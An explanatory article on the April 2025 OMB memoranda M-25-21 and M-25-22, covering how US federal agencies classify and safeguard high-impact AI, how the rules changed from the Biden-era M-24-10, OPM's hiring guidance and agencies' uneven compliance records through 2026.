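# OMB memoranda M-25-21 and M-25-22 on how US federal agencies use and buy AI

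## What are the two memoranda, and how much did they change?

M-25-21 and M-25-22 are instructions on artificial intelligence that the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued to federal agencies in April 2025. OMB is the White House office that carries out the president's policies for running the government internally, and its director, Russell Vought, signed both documents. M-25-21, Vought's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), governs how agencies use AI, and M-25-22, his *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), governs how they buy it. They replaced two Biden-era memoranda, M-24-10 on use and M-24-18 on purchasing. OMB sent the new memoranda to agencies on 3 April and released them to the public on 7 April, according to the law firm DLA Piper's briefing *White House releases guidance for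 AI acquisition and use in government* (2025).

An OMB memorandum binds agencies and sits between a president's general principles and an agency's daily practice. In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), the computer scientist Sorelle Friedler and the law professor Andrew Selbst call such a document an "intermediate instrument". They explain that it must be specific enough for OMB to check, yet general enough to fit both the Interior Department's software for spotting invasive bullfrogs and a Veterans Affairs model that estimates patients' risk of suicide. OMB's technical office could not supervise thousands of such uses itself, so OMB prescribes procedures, such as testing and monitoring, and leaves most judgements about results to the agency. In Canada, an agency instead fills in a questionnaire, and the resulting risk score determines which safeguards and approvals the system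 needs.

The memoranda do not directly bind anyone outside the government. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) points out that the government normally has to write the rules into its purchasing regulations to hold contractors to them. The memoranda also give the public no enforceable rights. A footnote to M-25-21 states that it "does not create rights or obligations for the public", wording that OMB carried over from M-24-10. If an agency's AI wrongly refuses someone a benefit, that person must therefore seek a remedy under some other law.

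### Legal basis

Both memoranda are based on acts of Congress as well as presidential orders. In December 2020, Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13960, which set nine principles for federal AI, including accuracy, safety and transparency, and required agencies to keep inventories of their AI uses. The AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to issue guidance to agencies. The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 repeated that requirement, directed OMB to draw on the nine principles, and extended the guidance to contracts. Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 then called for minimum safeguards wherever government AI affects people's rights or safety. OMB, then led by Shalanda Young, carried this out in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the memorandum known as M-24-10.

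Trump revoked Biden's order at the start of his second term. On 23 January 2025 he signed Executive Order 14179, which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The order gave OMB sixty days to revise both Biden memoranda, and OMB missed that deadline by ten days.

OMB still had to have a policy after the revocation because the two statutes remained in force, and M-25-21 cites the 2020 act as the source of that requirement. OMB also kept the chief AI officers and the agency governance boards. It could probably have dropped both in 2025, because M-24-10 had based them on Biden's order rather than the statutes.

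### Scope

M-25-21 applies to nearly the whole executive branch, including the independent regulatory agencies, which Executive Order 13960 had left out. Some duties apply only to the 24 largest departments and agencies, known as CFO Act agencies after the Chief Financial Officers Act. The memorandum defines AI broadly and excludes no system for being too simple. Friedler and Selbst note that the definition therefore covers ordinary statistical regression, such as the models Veterans Affairs uses to sort patients by risk. It does not cover software that only follows human-written rules.

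Neither memorandum covers AI that is part of a national security system, which is a government information system used for intelligence, military or similar purposes. According to CADE's *White House directs faster AI adoption across US national security agencies* (2026), National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 has set policy for that field since June 2026. It directs defence, intelligence, homeland security, energy and other national security agencies to adopt AI faster while keeping oversight of civil liberties, privacy and reliability.

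M-25-22 does not apply to the intelligence agencies. M-25-21 exempts them only from certain duties, mainly the inventories and the risk-management practices, though it encourages them to follow those practices anyway. The Defense Department is subject to M-25-21 but does not have to list its individual uses of AI.

Both memoranda also exclude the regulation of private AI, as well as basic and applied research unless its purpose is to build an AI application for the agency. The rules don't apply when an agency examines a company's product because it suspects the company of breaking the law, but they do apply if the agency uses the same product to investigate somebody else. For purchasing, M-25-22 also excludes common commercial products with some AI embedded in them, such as a word processor that corrects grammar, and AI that a contractor uses on its own initiative while doing the work.

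### Officials, boards and plans

Every agency must have a chief AI officer, who promotes the adoption of AI and oversees its risks. At a CFO Act agency, the officer must hold a senior executive post or its equivalent. At other agencies, the officer must be at least grade 14 on the civil service's General Schedule, one grade below the minimum in M-24-10. The officer advises the agency head, maintains the inventory, helps track spending on AI, and runs the process for identifying and monitoring "high-impact" AI, the consequential uses to which the memorandum's safeguards apply. Brookings reports that at least 57 agencies had appointed such an officer by July 2024, which means many needed only to keep their existing officer.

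M-25-21 lets an agency appoint its chief information, data or technology officer as chief AI officer, provided that person has significant expertise in AI. Young had allowed this too, but at the large agencies she had also required that AI specifically, "as opposed to data or IT issues in general", be a primary role of whoever held the post. M-25-21 has no such condition, so a chief information officer can more easily treat the post as a secondary role.

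Each CFO Act agency must also convene an AI governance board, though an existing body may serve. An official at deputy-secretary level chairs it, the chief AI officer is vice-chair, and the members must include people responsible for IT, cybersecurity, data, budget, statistics, law, privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. M-25-21 drops three provisions of M-24-10, which had required the full board to meet at least twice a year, reserved a seat for equity, and suggested inviting the inspector general's office, the agency's internal watchdog. Officials from procurement and human resources, once mandatory members, now attend "when relevant".

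OMB convenes and chairs the Chief AI Officer Council, which coordinates AI use across government, outside national security systems, and develops shared templates. Its members are the chief AI officers of the CFO Act agencies, representatives of the White House science office and the Director of National Intelligence, and any others the chair adds. The council will lapse in April 2030, five years after the memorandum, unless OMB's director extends it.

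Perhaps the most consequential change in governance is in who accepts the risks of an AI use. M-25-21 requires agencies to let trained and accountable officials "at the lowest appropriate level" assess and accept those risks, preferably the officials responsible for the program's results. M-24-10 had put risk assessment among the chief AI officer's own duties. This should speed up decisions, and the person who accepts the risk will probably know the program well, but will often also be the one who most wants the tool.

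M-25-21 requires much the same paperwork as M-24-10. CFO Act agencies must publish an AI strategy that covers their most important current and planned uses, their "maturity" (roughly, their capacity to adopt AI and manage its risks), and their plans for infrastructure, data and staff. They have 180 days to do this, down from 365 under M-24-10. Every agency must publish a compliance plan, or a written statement that it neither uses nor expects to use covered AI, and must do so again every two years until 2036. All agencies except the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies must update an inventory of their AI uses at least once a year, send it to OMB and post a public version. M-25-21 drops M-24-10's requirement that agencies report annual totals for the uses they are allowed to leave out of these inventories, including the number that affected rights or safety.

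The earlier M-24-10 only advised agencies to assess the possible benefits of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) and set up safeguards. M-25-21 includes a written generative AI policy in its list of required actions, although the passage describing the policy uses "should" rather than "must".

| Deadline | Who | What |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June 2025 (60 days) | Every agency | Name or retain a chief AI officer |
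| 2 July 2025 (90 days) | CFO Act agencies | Convene a governance board |
| 2 July 2025 (90 days) | OMB | Convene the Chief AI Officer Council |
| 12 July 2025 (100 days) | General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency | Plan public guides to buying AI |
| 30 September 2025 (180 days) | CFO Act agencies | Publish an AI strategy |
| 30 September 2025 (180 days) | Every agency | Publish a compliance plan; apply M-25-22 to new solicitations and contract renewals |
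| 20 October 2025 (200 days) | GSA | Open an internal online library on buying AI |
| 20 October 2025 (200 days) | Every agency | Set a standard process for data ownership and intellectual property in AI purchases |
| 29 December 2025 (270 days) | Every agency | Update IT, data, cybersecurity, privacy and purchasing policies; write a generative AI policy |
| 3 April 2026 (365 days) | Every agency outside the intelligence community | Document the safeguards for high-impact AI, or stop using it |
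| Every year | Every agency except Defense and intelligence | Update and publish the inventory |

M-25-22 calls for full compliance after 180 days, yet gives agencies 270 days to bring their purchasing procedures into line with it. M-24-10 had required safeguards comparable to those in M-25-21 by 1 December 2024, subject to extensions. That deadline had already passed when M-25-21 moved it to April 2026, giving agencies another sixteen months.

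### A shorter text with another emphasis

Friedler and Selbst count about 14,700 words in M-24-10 and about 9,700 in M-25-21. Young opened M-24-10 with the need to seize the opportunities of AI while managing its risks, "particularly those affecting the rights and safety of the public". Vought opens M-25-21 with American dominance in AI and asks for a "forward-leaning and pro-innovation approach", although he too requires strong safeguards for civil rights, civil liberties and privacy. M-24-10 listed the climate crisis, food insecurity and equitable outcomes among the purposes for which agencies might use AI. The corresponding passage in M-25-21 lists accessible services, efficiency, national security and economic competitiveness. Vought also asks agencies to favour AI products from the United States.

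The chief AI officer's responsibilities changed in the same way. M-24-10 listed 21, including promoting equity and inclusion in the agency's AI governance. M-25-21 lists ten, starting with promoting responsible innovation and adoption. Overseeing compliance with the risk rules is still on the list, but lower down.

M-25-21 loosened the requirement to publish AI code, which outsiders could use to inspect the government's tools. M-24-10 had required agencies to publish the code of their custom-built AI as open source, with exceptions for matters such as security and contractual limits. Under M-25-21, agencies must share this code within the government, subject to the same exceptions, but have to publish it only "where practicable".

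### First verdicts

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) claimed that the policies "fundamentally shift perspectives and direction from the prior Administration". It also recast the chief AI officers as "change agents and AI advocates". In the White House announcement, Greg Barbaccia of OMB blamed the slow adoption of AI largely on unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated purchasing.

Outside analysts saw much less of a break. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that M-25-21 was a "refinement and iteration of what was already in place". He thought agencies had no reason to discard their earlier work and would find one high-impact category easier to apply than Biden's two. Dennis Hirsch, who directs a program on data and governance at Ohio State University's law school, noticed important omissions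 but also "more overlap than I expected". In a commentary of 8 May, Brookings called the continuity "more striking than the change".

The analysts describe the governance structure more accurately than the White House does. The memoranda keep the officers, boards, council, plans and inventories, as well as the rule that an agency must stop using high-impact AI that fails to meet the safeguards. The White House's description does fit the memoranda's tone and order of priorities.

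Friedler and Selbst, writing later in 2025, also stress the continuity, but they are more critical of what OMB took out. Friedler has a stake, since she contributed to M-24-10 and helped write the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, the 2022 White House paper on which it drew. Still, their comparison rests on wording that anyone can check. They find that OMB moved away from individual rights by dropping the duties to notify people harmed by an AI-assisted decision and to let people opt out. They also find that OMB retreated from its concern with discrimination. M-25-21 omits the words "equity" and "bias" and refers only to unlawful discrimination, whereas M-24-10 directed agencies to mitigate harmful bias whether or not it broke the law.

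The two authors think OMB more likely made these cuts to weaken the rules, but they admit that some may have an innocent explanation. M-24-10 gave some instructions twice, once for AI in general and once for AI that affected rights, and anyone merging the two categories would have deleted the repetition. Their best evidence for a deliberate weakening is another 2025 order, in which Trump rejected "disparate impact", the doctrine that a neutral-looking practice can be illegal because it falls harder on one group. Biased software usually does harm in this way. If agencies have to look only for unlawful discrimination, and the administration counts less discrimination as unlawful, they have less to look for. M-25-21 still counts discriminatory outputs among the risks of AI, and OMB could hardly have dropped the subject altogether, given the AI in Government Act.

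Anex-Ries told the IAPP of a more immediate worry, a "clear tension" between the memoranda and reports about the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team. The team was reportedly feeding sensitive data to AI and using AI to decide whether federal employees should keep their jobs. M-25-21 presumes AI to be high-impact when it is a principal basis for dismissing federal staff, but agencies had until April 2026 to put the safeguards in place.

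## Which uses of AI count as high-impact, and what must an agency then do?

Most of the safeguards in M-25-21 apply only to high-impact AI, so an agency must first decide which of its uses belong in that category. Vought sets two conditions. The AI's output has to serve as "a principal basis" for a decision or action, and that decision or action has to have a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on at least one of six interests:

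- the civil rights, civil liberties or privacy of a person or organisation
- their access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs
- their access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, including valuable property and sensitive or classified information

The high-impact label applies to a use of AI, not to a product. A language model would be high-impact if an agency let it decide who gets a housing loan, but not if the agency used it to tidy up a press release.

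### The presumption and how to rebut it

M-25-21 lists fifteen kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact. In law enforcement, they include identifying suspects, forecasting crime, matching faces or fingerprints, monitoring social media, and making decisions about bail, sentencing or parole. The entry on public benefits covers deciding applications, checking whether people remain eligible, detecting fraud and setting penalties. Another covers risk assessments of foreign nationals seeking to enter or stay in the United States, including in asylum and detention cases. The medical entry includes diagnosis, treatment and the allocation of care under public insurance. The entry on federal employment includes screening applicants and decisions about pay, discipline and dismissal. The list is not exhaustive, so agencies must also check unlisted uses against the definition of high-impact.

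An agency can rebut the presumption by having an "appropriate agency official", whom M-25-21 does not identify further, notify the chief AI officer in writing that the use does not meet the definition. This finding is called a "determination". The chief AI officer may overrule it at any time and must give it to OMB on request, although a table at the end of the memorandum requires agencies to report determinations every year. The agency must also publish a summary of each determination and the reasons for it, as far as law and government policy allow.

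M-24-10 was stricter. It reserved the decision for the chief AI officer personally and required a documented risk assessment of the particular system in its context. The officer then had 30 days to report the decision to OMB, and the agency had to certify every year that it was still valid.

The new presumption is also weaker than it looks, because it applies only to AI "that serves as a principal basis" for an agency's decision or action, which is usually the point in dispute. Under a literal reading, an agency that thinks its policing tool is not a principal basis for its decisions has no presumption to rebut and need not file a determination. Under M-24-10, the presumption applied if the AI would "control or significantly influence" the outcome, so an agency at least had to document why an influential tool did not qualify.

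### The seven minimum practices

Once a use counts as high-impact, the agency must carry out seven minimum practices:

1. Testing before deployment. The tests must reflect the results the agency expects in the real world, and the agency must plan how to reduce the risks. If it has no access to the code, model or data, it can query the system and study the answers, or give the vendor test data and obtain the results.
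2. An impact assessment, which the agency completes before deployment and updates over the system's life.
3. Ongoing monitoring. "Where feasible", the agency tests the system and has people review it periodically for harmful effects, including possible breaches of privacy or civil rights law.
4. Training for the people who operate the AI, specific to that system and how they use it.
5. Human oversight and accountability suited to the use. "When practicable", the system also needs a fail-safe. Vought accepts that nobody can approve every action in advance, for example when a safety device has to react at once.
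6. Human review and appeals. People must have access to a timely human review of an AI-enabled decision and a chance to appeal against its negative effects, "when appropriate". An agency may adapt an appeals process it already has.
7. Feedback from users and the public, "where appropriate", which the agency must use in its decisions about the AI. It can collect this through surveys, usability tests or hearings, for instance.

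The impact assessment is the most detailed of these. The agency states the AI's purpose and its expected benefit compared with the existing process. It summarises the data behind the system, judges whether they suit the task, and describes any information they contain about legally protected groups. It explains how using the AI, or not using it, could affect privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, and how it plans to guard against harm. The assessment also includes a schedule for reassessment and an estimate of costs and savings. Someone in the agency who took no part in developing the system reviews the assessment for gaps, and then the official who accepts the risk signs it.

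The agency must attach the reviewer's comments and show them to the official who accepts the risk, but the reviewer cannot block that official from signing. Under M-24-10, the chief AI officer, an oversight board or an office with testing duties had to check that the expected benefits outweighed the risks. M-24-10 also told agencies not to use AI whose benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" its risks. M-25-21 requires agencies to document the benefits and risks but does not specify how the two must compare. An agency must still stop using the AI if it cannot properly mitigate the risks.

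Friedler and Selbst distinguish strict requirements, such as testing before deployment, from practices that agencies apply only "where appropriate", such as public feedback. Appeals and feedback, the two practices that give outsiders a role, are both in the second group, and M-25-21 has no criteria for what is appropriate. The earlier memorandum, M-24-10, had a similar qualifier, requiring appeals only "where practicable", but it required some other form of human oversight where an agency could not offer an appeal. M-25-21 has no such condition.

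### Pilots, waivers and the duty to stop

Pilot projects are exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. The agency must track these certifications centrally, let people opt in or out "when possible", and still apply the practices "where practicable". M-25-21 does not limit how many people a pilot can involve or how many months it can last. M-24-10 had no comparable exemption. It encouraged pilots as a last stage of testing, and exempted AI only while an agency was evaluating it for purchase or testing it to meet the rules.

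For other high-impact uses, the chief AI officer can waive one or more practices after a written risk assessment of the specific system. M-25-21 allows a waiver only if following the practice would increase the overall risks to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer cannot delegate this decision, must report it to OMB within 30 days, and must certify every year that the waiver is still valid. The agency also publishes a summary. These rules are the same as M-24-10's, apart from small changes.

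A waiver thus requires more of an agency than a determination that a use is not high-impact, even though it usually exempts the use from fewer practices. A waived use remains high-impact, and any practices that the officer has not waived still apply. A determination exempts the use from all seven practices, yet a lower-ranking official can make it without a formal risk assessment. An agency that finds the practices burdensome therefore has an incentive to argue that a use is not high-impact.

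If a high-impact use does not comply and has no waiver or pilot exemption, the agency must "safely discontinue" the AI function. M-24-10 had the same rule but let agencies ask OMB for an extension of up to a year for a particular use. M-25-21 contains no such provision.

### Which of the Biden-era safeguards survived?

M-24-10 divided consequential AI into two categories. AI was "safety-impacting" if it could significantly affect human life or well-being, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. It was "rights-impacting" if it significantly affected a particular person's or organisation's civil rights, equal opportunities or access to critical services. M-24-10 set nine minimum practices for both categories and six more for rights-impacting AI. M-25-21 merged the categories, left out the environment, and applied one set of seven practices to all high-impact AI. The requirements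 for appeals and public feedback, which had covered only rights-impacting AI, now formally apply to safety systems too.

| Safeguard | M-24-10 | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and impact assessment | Required | Kept, in less detail |
| Operator training | Required, including how to combat undue trust in the AI | Kept, without that detail |
| Human review of a system in use | At least once a year | Periodic, "where feasible" |
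| Public involvement | Agencies must consult affected communities | Agencies must offer a way to give feedback, "where appropriate" |
| Appeals | For rights-impacting AI, where practicable | For all high-impact AI, "when appropriate" |
| Notice that a service relies on AI | Required if it is likely to affect the people using it | Dropped |
| Notice of an adverse AI-assisted decision | Required for rights-impacting AI | Dropped |
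| Option of a human alternative | Required for rights-impacting AI, where practicable | Dropped, except in pilots "when possible" |
| Tests for disparities between demographic groups | Required for rights-impacting AI | Dropped |

M-25-21 drops the notice requirement in M-24-10, which weakens the appeals it keeps. Under M-24-10, an agency that used AI to refuse someone a benefit had to tell the person so, explain how to contact the agency, and mention any right to appeal. Under M-25-21, the person may be able to appeal but never learn that AI played a part, unless another law requires the agency to disclose it.

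Even under M-24-10, agencies did not have to offer an opt-out from AI used only to detect fraud, deal with cybersecurity incidents or support a criminal investigation. An agency's chief AI officer could also waive the opt-out if the human alternative would be less fair or if offering the opt-out would cause the agency undue hardship.

The change to discrimination testing probably matters more. Young required agencies to measure whether a system performed significantly worse for some demographic groups and check whether other data could act as a proxy for a protected trait such as race. If an agency could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination, it had to stop using the AI for its decisions, as far as the law allowed. M-25-21 still requires agencies to plan against harms such as unlawful discrimination and to monitor for breaches of civil rights law, but it does not require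 them to compare results across groups. Without that comparison, an agency could easily miss that a tool wrongly rejects older applicants more often than younger ones.

The list of presumed uses also shrank. M-24-10 had two lists of fourteen entries each, with medical uses on both. Friedler and Selbst point out that Vought removed election integrity and a wide range of educational uses. He also removed detecting emotions, imitating a person's voice or likeness without consent, and making recommendations on adoption and child custody. These uses can still count as high-impact. AI that decides who receives federal student aid would still meet the definition, because access to education is one of the six interests. However, an agency that concludes otherwise no longer has to rebut a presumption.

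### What is a "principal basis"?

M-25-21 does not define "principal basis", although most disputes over classification will depend on what the term means. The memo states that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight of the decision, and section 7 recognises that AI can create risks even when it "merely informs" a decision. Footnote 27 nevertheless allows AI to be part of the decision process in a listed category without being high-impact, because its output may not "actually" be a principal basis for the decision.

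These passages are compatible if section 7 describes where risks arise and the definition covers the uses OMB chose to regulate. On that reading, though, OMB acknowledges that some uses are risky but does not require safeguards for them.

This gap predates the Trump administration. Young used "principal basis" in M-24-10, alongside almost the same passage on risk. The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights had a broader test. As Friedler and Selbst note, it covered systems with "the potential to meaningfully impact" people or communities, which would more easily include AI that only advises an official.

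Under M-25-21, AI can be high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision. A decision can have more than one principal basis, so an AI score that counts as much as an interview could qualify. M-25-22 instead refers to "the primary basis", which suggests a single dominant reason, and the same score might not meet that definition. The difference is probably a drafting slip, since the footnote in M-25-22 attributes its definition to M-25-21 and also words one of the six interests differently. M-25-21 should therefore prevail. Even so, purchasing teams must judge early whether a system is likely to have high-impact uses, and a team that relies on the wording in M-25-22 could miss some.

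### An example: AI that evaluates job applicants

In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, published its own interpretation of the test. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, OPM director Scott Kupor (2026) urged agencies to adopt AI throughout hiring, partly to cut the average time to hire to 80 days. The average is now 87 days, according to OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, in *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*.

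Suppose an agency uses AI to check résumés against a job's minimum qualifications. Screening applicants is on the list of uses presumed to be high-impact, and OPM applies that presumption before anyone has decided whether the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision. The agency therefore needs a written determination to treat the use as not high-impact, which is stricter than the literal reading of M-25-21. Since rejection plainly affects a person's access to employment, the only remaining question is whether the output is a principal basis for the decision.

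Kupor calls this inquiry "functional, not formal". The agency must identify what actually justifies the decision, which a human signature alone does not establish. But if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result, OPM considers that review to be the justification, so the AI's output is generally not a principal basis.

In the résumé example, the AI may find and summarise the relevant passages, with references to the documents. The official must consider the whole application and justify the decision from the documents themselves. The agency must also check samples of the AI's work for accuracy, especially where a decision would eliminate an applicant. If all these conditions are met, OPM would typically not consider the use high-impact. But if officials in practice just approve what the AI proposes, the use is high-impact and the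 seven practices apply.

Kupor extends this reasoning to tools with more influence. AI may recommend rejecting an applicant without the use being high-impact, unless the official's recorded reasons merely repeat the AI's. It may also score and rank candidates, provided an official can trace each score to the agency's scoring plan and the applicant's answers. The official may check a summary of how the score was derived. If nobody can review how the AI reached a score, the score is likely a principal basis for the decision, even if an official certifies it.

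This reasoning is sound in principle but hard to apply. Kupor requires that the official would reach the same result from the source documents, and the only sure way to check that is to read them. Doing so for every applicant would save the official little time, and skipping any means relying on the AI. Kupor evidently expects some reliance, because he wants enough sampling "to support the official's reliance". People also tend to favour a computer's suggestions and overlook evidence against them, so an official may sincerely write down independent reasons for a conclusion that the AI prompted.

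Applicants keep some protection even when a use falls outside the high-impact category. The agency must still show that its selection criteria relate to the job, apply veterans' preference correctly, meet disability and privacy rules, keep auditable records, and leave existing routes for reconsideration open. It does not have to carry out M-25-21's independently reviewed impact assessment or the other minimum practices. Kupor wrote the guidance in consultation with OMB, but it is not an official OMB determination. Agencies remain responsible for their own decisions, and M-25-21 prevails if the guidance conflicts with it.

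In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology called the guidance generally a positive step because it gives agencies clear instructions. But he objected that a tool can have "a really significant impact on an outcome" and still fall outside the high-impact category. For example, he said AI summaries and recommendations used to evaluate applicants would "pretty logically" have a large effect on who gets the job.

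Starr, by contrast, writes that agencies had been "overly cautious" and too often assumed that any use of AI in hiring was high-impact. He argues that an employee who tries something new risks being accused of misusing AI, while other parts of the agency benefit from faster hiring. He also maintains that the job requirements and the résumé determine whether an applicant is qualified, so AI that highlights the relevant lines is not the basis of the decision when the official considers the whole application.

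Starr is persuasive about highlighting, but his argument is weaker for AI that ranks candidates, because the ranking can determine who gets serious attention. Kupor and Anex-Ries also agree that the high-impact label does not forbid a use. An agency that is too cautious in applying the label therefore takes on extra work and paperwork and may delay a useful tool, while one that is not cautious enough exposes applicants to a tool that it may never have put through an independent review.

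Kupor's guidance covers AI that drafts interview questions and AI that scores assessments, but not AI that conducts interviews. CBS News' *AI interviews rolling out for some federal government hires, sources say* reported in early September 2026 that the government would begin using AI in interviews for some applicants within days.

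## Have agencies followed the rules for high-impact AI?

Agencies have only partly followed the rules, as far as their own records show. By the 3 April 2026 deadline, some agencies had recorded safeguards for all their high-impact tools, and others had relabelled tools so that the safeguards no longer applied. Several departments with sensitive uses had published nothing new. Most of the evidence comes from agencies' inventories of their own AI. An entry shows what AI an agency reports using and which safeguards it claims, but not whether those safeguards work. A blank may mean that the agency skipped a step or only that it didn't record it.

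### The 2025 inventories

OMB first told agencies to publish their 2025 inventories by 2 December 2025, then moved the deadline to 28 January because of a 43-day government shutdown. In April 2026 it released a combined file of 3,611 uses, about 70% more than in 2024 (FedScoop, *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives an increase of 105% because it uses a count of 1,757 for 2024, but the consolidated total for that year was 2,133, according to PYMNTS's *Washington Is Putting AI to Work Across Federal Agencies*.

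Some of that growth comes only from better reporting. NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425, mainly because it began to list research projects it had previously left out. But the total also understates everyday use, because OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies certify many common commercial products in bulk. Agencies must still list every high-impact use individually.

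In 2025, agencies labelled 445 uses, or 12.3%, as high-impact. In 2024, they had put 351 uses, or 16.5%, in the Biden-era categories, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). NASA's research projects account for part of the fall in share. Without NASA, the 2025 share would be about 14%.

| Agency | Reported uses | High-impact | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
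| Veterans Affairs | 367 | 215 | 59% |
| Justice | 314 | 114 | 36% |
| Homeland Security | 238 | 55 | 23% |
| Energy | 340 | 29 | 9% |
| Health and Human Services | 447 | 2 | 0.4% |
| NASA | 425 | 1 | 0.2% |

To check whether agencies had dropped the label from risky tools, Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years by agency and name. Agencies kept a high-impact label on 175, or about 85%, of the matched uses they had flagged in 2024. They removed it from 32, including nine Justice Department law enforcement tools, and added it to eight others. This is evidence against wholesale relabelling, although the comparison misses any tool that an agency renamed.

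The labels are inconsistent even within departments. Two Justice Department offices listed what appears to be the same tool for predicting whether prisoners will reoffend, one as high-impact and the other as not. At the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) took tools out of the high-impact category if their output was not a "principal basis" for a decision, but Customs and Border Protection (CBP) kept the label on tools whose output it said was not the sole basis.

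The low count at Health and Human Services has drawn the most suspicion. The department had flagged four uses in 2024, and FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* found that none is now listed as high-impact. One of the four is a system from the data company Palantir that extracts details about parents from notices on children separated from their families at the border. The department said the tool only extracts data and is not a principal basis for any decision. That reading is defensible because staff use the tool to check whether the notices are complete.

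The department's treatment of one planned tool is harder to defend. The tool would read essays from scholarship applicants and "do the first cut at scoring". That score could matter as much as a ranking of job candidates, but the department does not list the tool even as presumed high-impact. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology asked whether the department's reading of the definition was "faithful" or "opportunistic", and objected that its justifications were only two sentences long. The department did not answer FedScoop's questions.

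### The April 2026 deadline

Around the deadline, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to comply and looked at their posted inventories (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). Veterans Affairs, which had the most to document, filled in the nine compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, including software that helps review colonoscopies and breast exams. It retired four other uses or moved them back to pre-deployment, so the requirements did not apply to them. The Labor Department reported one high-impact tool, which removes personal information, and said it had paused or ended any use that fell short.

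Other answers did not match the agencies' inventories. NASA told FedScoop that its single high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its inventory listed the monitoring protocols as still in progress and the independent review as incomplete. The State Department had retired one high-impact use and recorded some of the practices for the other two, but gave no information on appeals for either. The General Services Administration said it had not needed to shut anything down, but its inventory did not sort uses by risk.

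The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, Commerce and Transportation had neither posted an update nor replied. Justice matters most because it has 114 high-impact uses. In January, none of the FBI's nine high-impact uses had a completed impact assessment, according to MeriTalk's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025*, and other parts of the department reported similar progress. Homeland Security published an update in July, but it is unclear whether the other four have done so.

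Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses across the government lacked some required information, counting safeguards still "in progress" as missing. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a tabulation of OMB's file, found an established appeal process for 16 of the 445 high-impact uses. Agencies described appeals as in progress for 78 and not applicable for 34, and left the field blank for 317. The true number of uses with an appeal process is probably higher than 16, because OMB's file appears to lack the fields that Veterans Affairs completed in April. Many of the blanks may also belong to tools that are not yet in use.

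### Mobile Fortify

Mobile Fortify is a phone app that immigration agents use to identify people in the field. An agent captures a face, fingerprints or an identity document, and the app sends the images to CBP's systems, which search government records and return possible matches with biographic details. The databases contain more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026), and agents have used them while detaining American protesters as well as suspected undocumented immigrants. Vanderbilt Law School's *Eyes Everywhere* (2026) cites an internal DHS document stating that people cannot decline a scan and that the department stores the scans for 15 years. DHS says the app is subject to "formal privacy oversight" and strict limits on data use.

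ICE and CBP both classified the app as high-impact, but ICE could deploy it before having to document any of the new safeguards. In DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory*, ICE gives 20 May 2025 as the day the app went into operation. That was less than seven weeks after OMB replaced the Biden-era rules and more than ten months before the new deadline.

In January 2026, after eight months of use, ICE still listed every practice as in progress, including pre-deployment testing. It had not identified the app's potential effects on people because it planned to do so in its impact assessment, which was unfinished. ICE also said it had not trained, tested or evaluated the matching models, which belong to CBP. CBP's entry for the app also listed incomplete practices.

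ICE had until 3 April to put the practices in place, obtain a waiver or stop using the app. DHS posted no update until July. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) dates the new entry to 12 June and quotes ICE's statement in it that "sufficient monitoring protocols have been established". ICE published no monitoring results or accuracy figures. Perhaps ICE had finished the work by April and was late only in reporting it. Otherwise it used the app for weeks in breach of M-25-21. The published entries do not show which happened, and Anex-Ries said people should have "pretty big questions" about the months between April and July.

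### Reclassification instead of waivers

Chief AI officers have rarely used their power to waive individual practices. FedScoop's survey describes one waiver in use, which lets the Energy Department skip the independent review for a tool that searches documents at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Energy lists that tool as not high-impact, which would mean it needed no waiver.

Determinations are far more common, with OMB's file listing 110 uses that agencies presumed to be high-impact and then determined were not. Around the April deadline, the Department of Energy also removed the label from its only two deployed high-impact uses, one of which was Microsoft's Copilot assistant at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The Environmental Protection Agency removed it from a records management system, and its one remaining deployed high-impact use had not yet met all the requirements. These removals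 may well be correct, since an office assistant or a filing system doesn't necessarily make decisions about people, but their timing suggests that the deadline prompted them.

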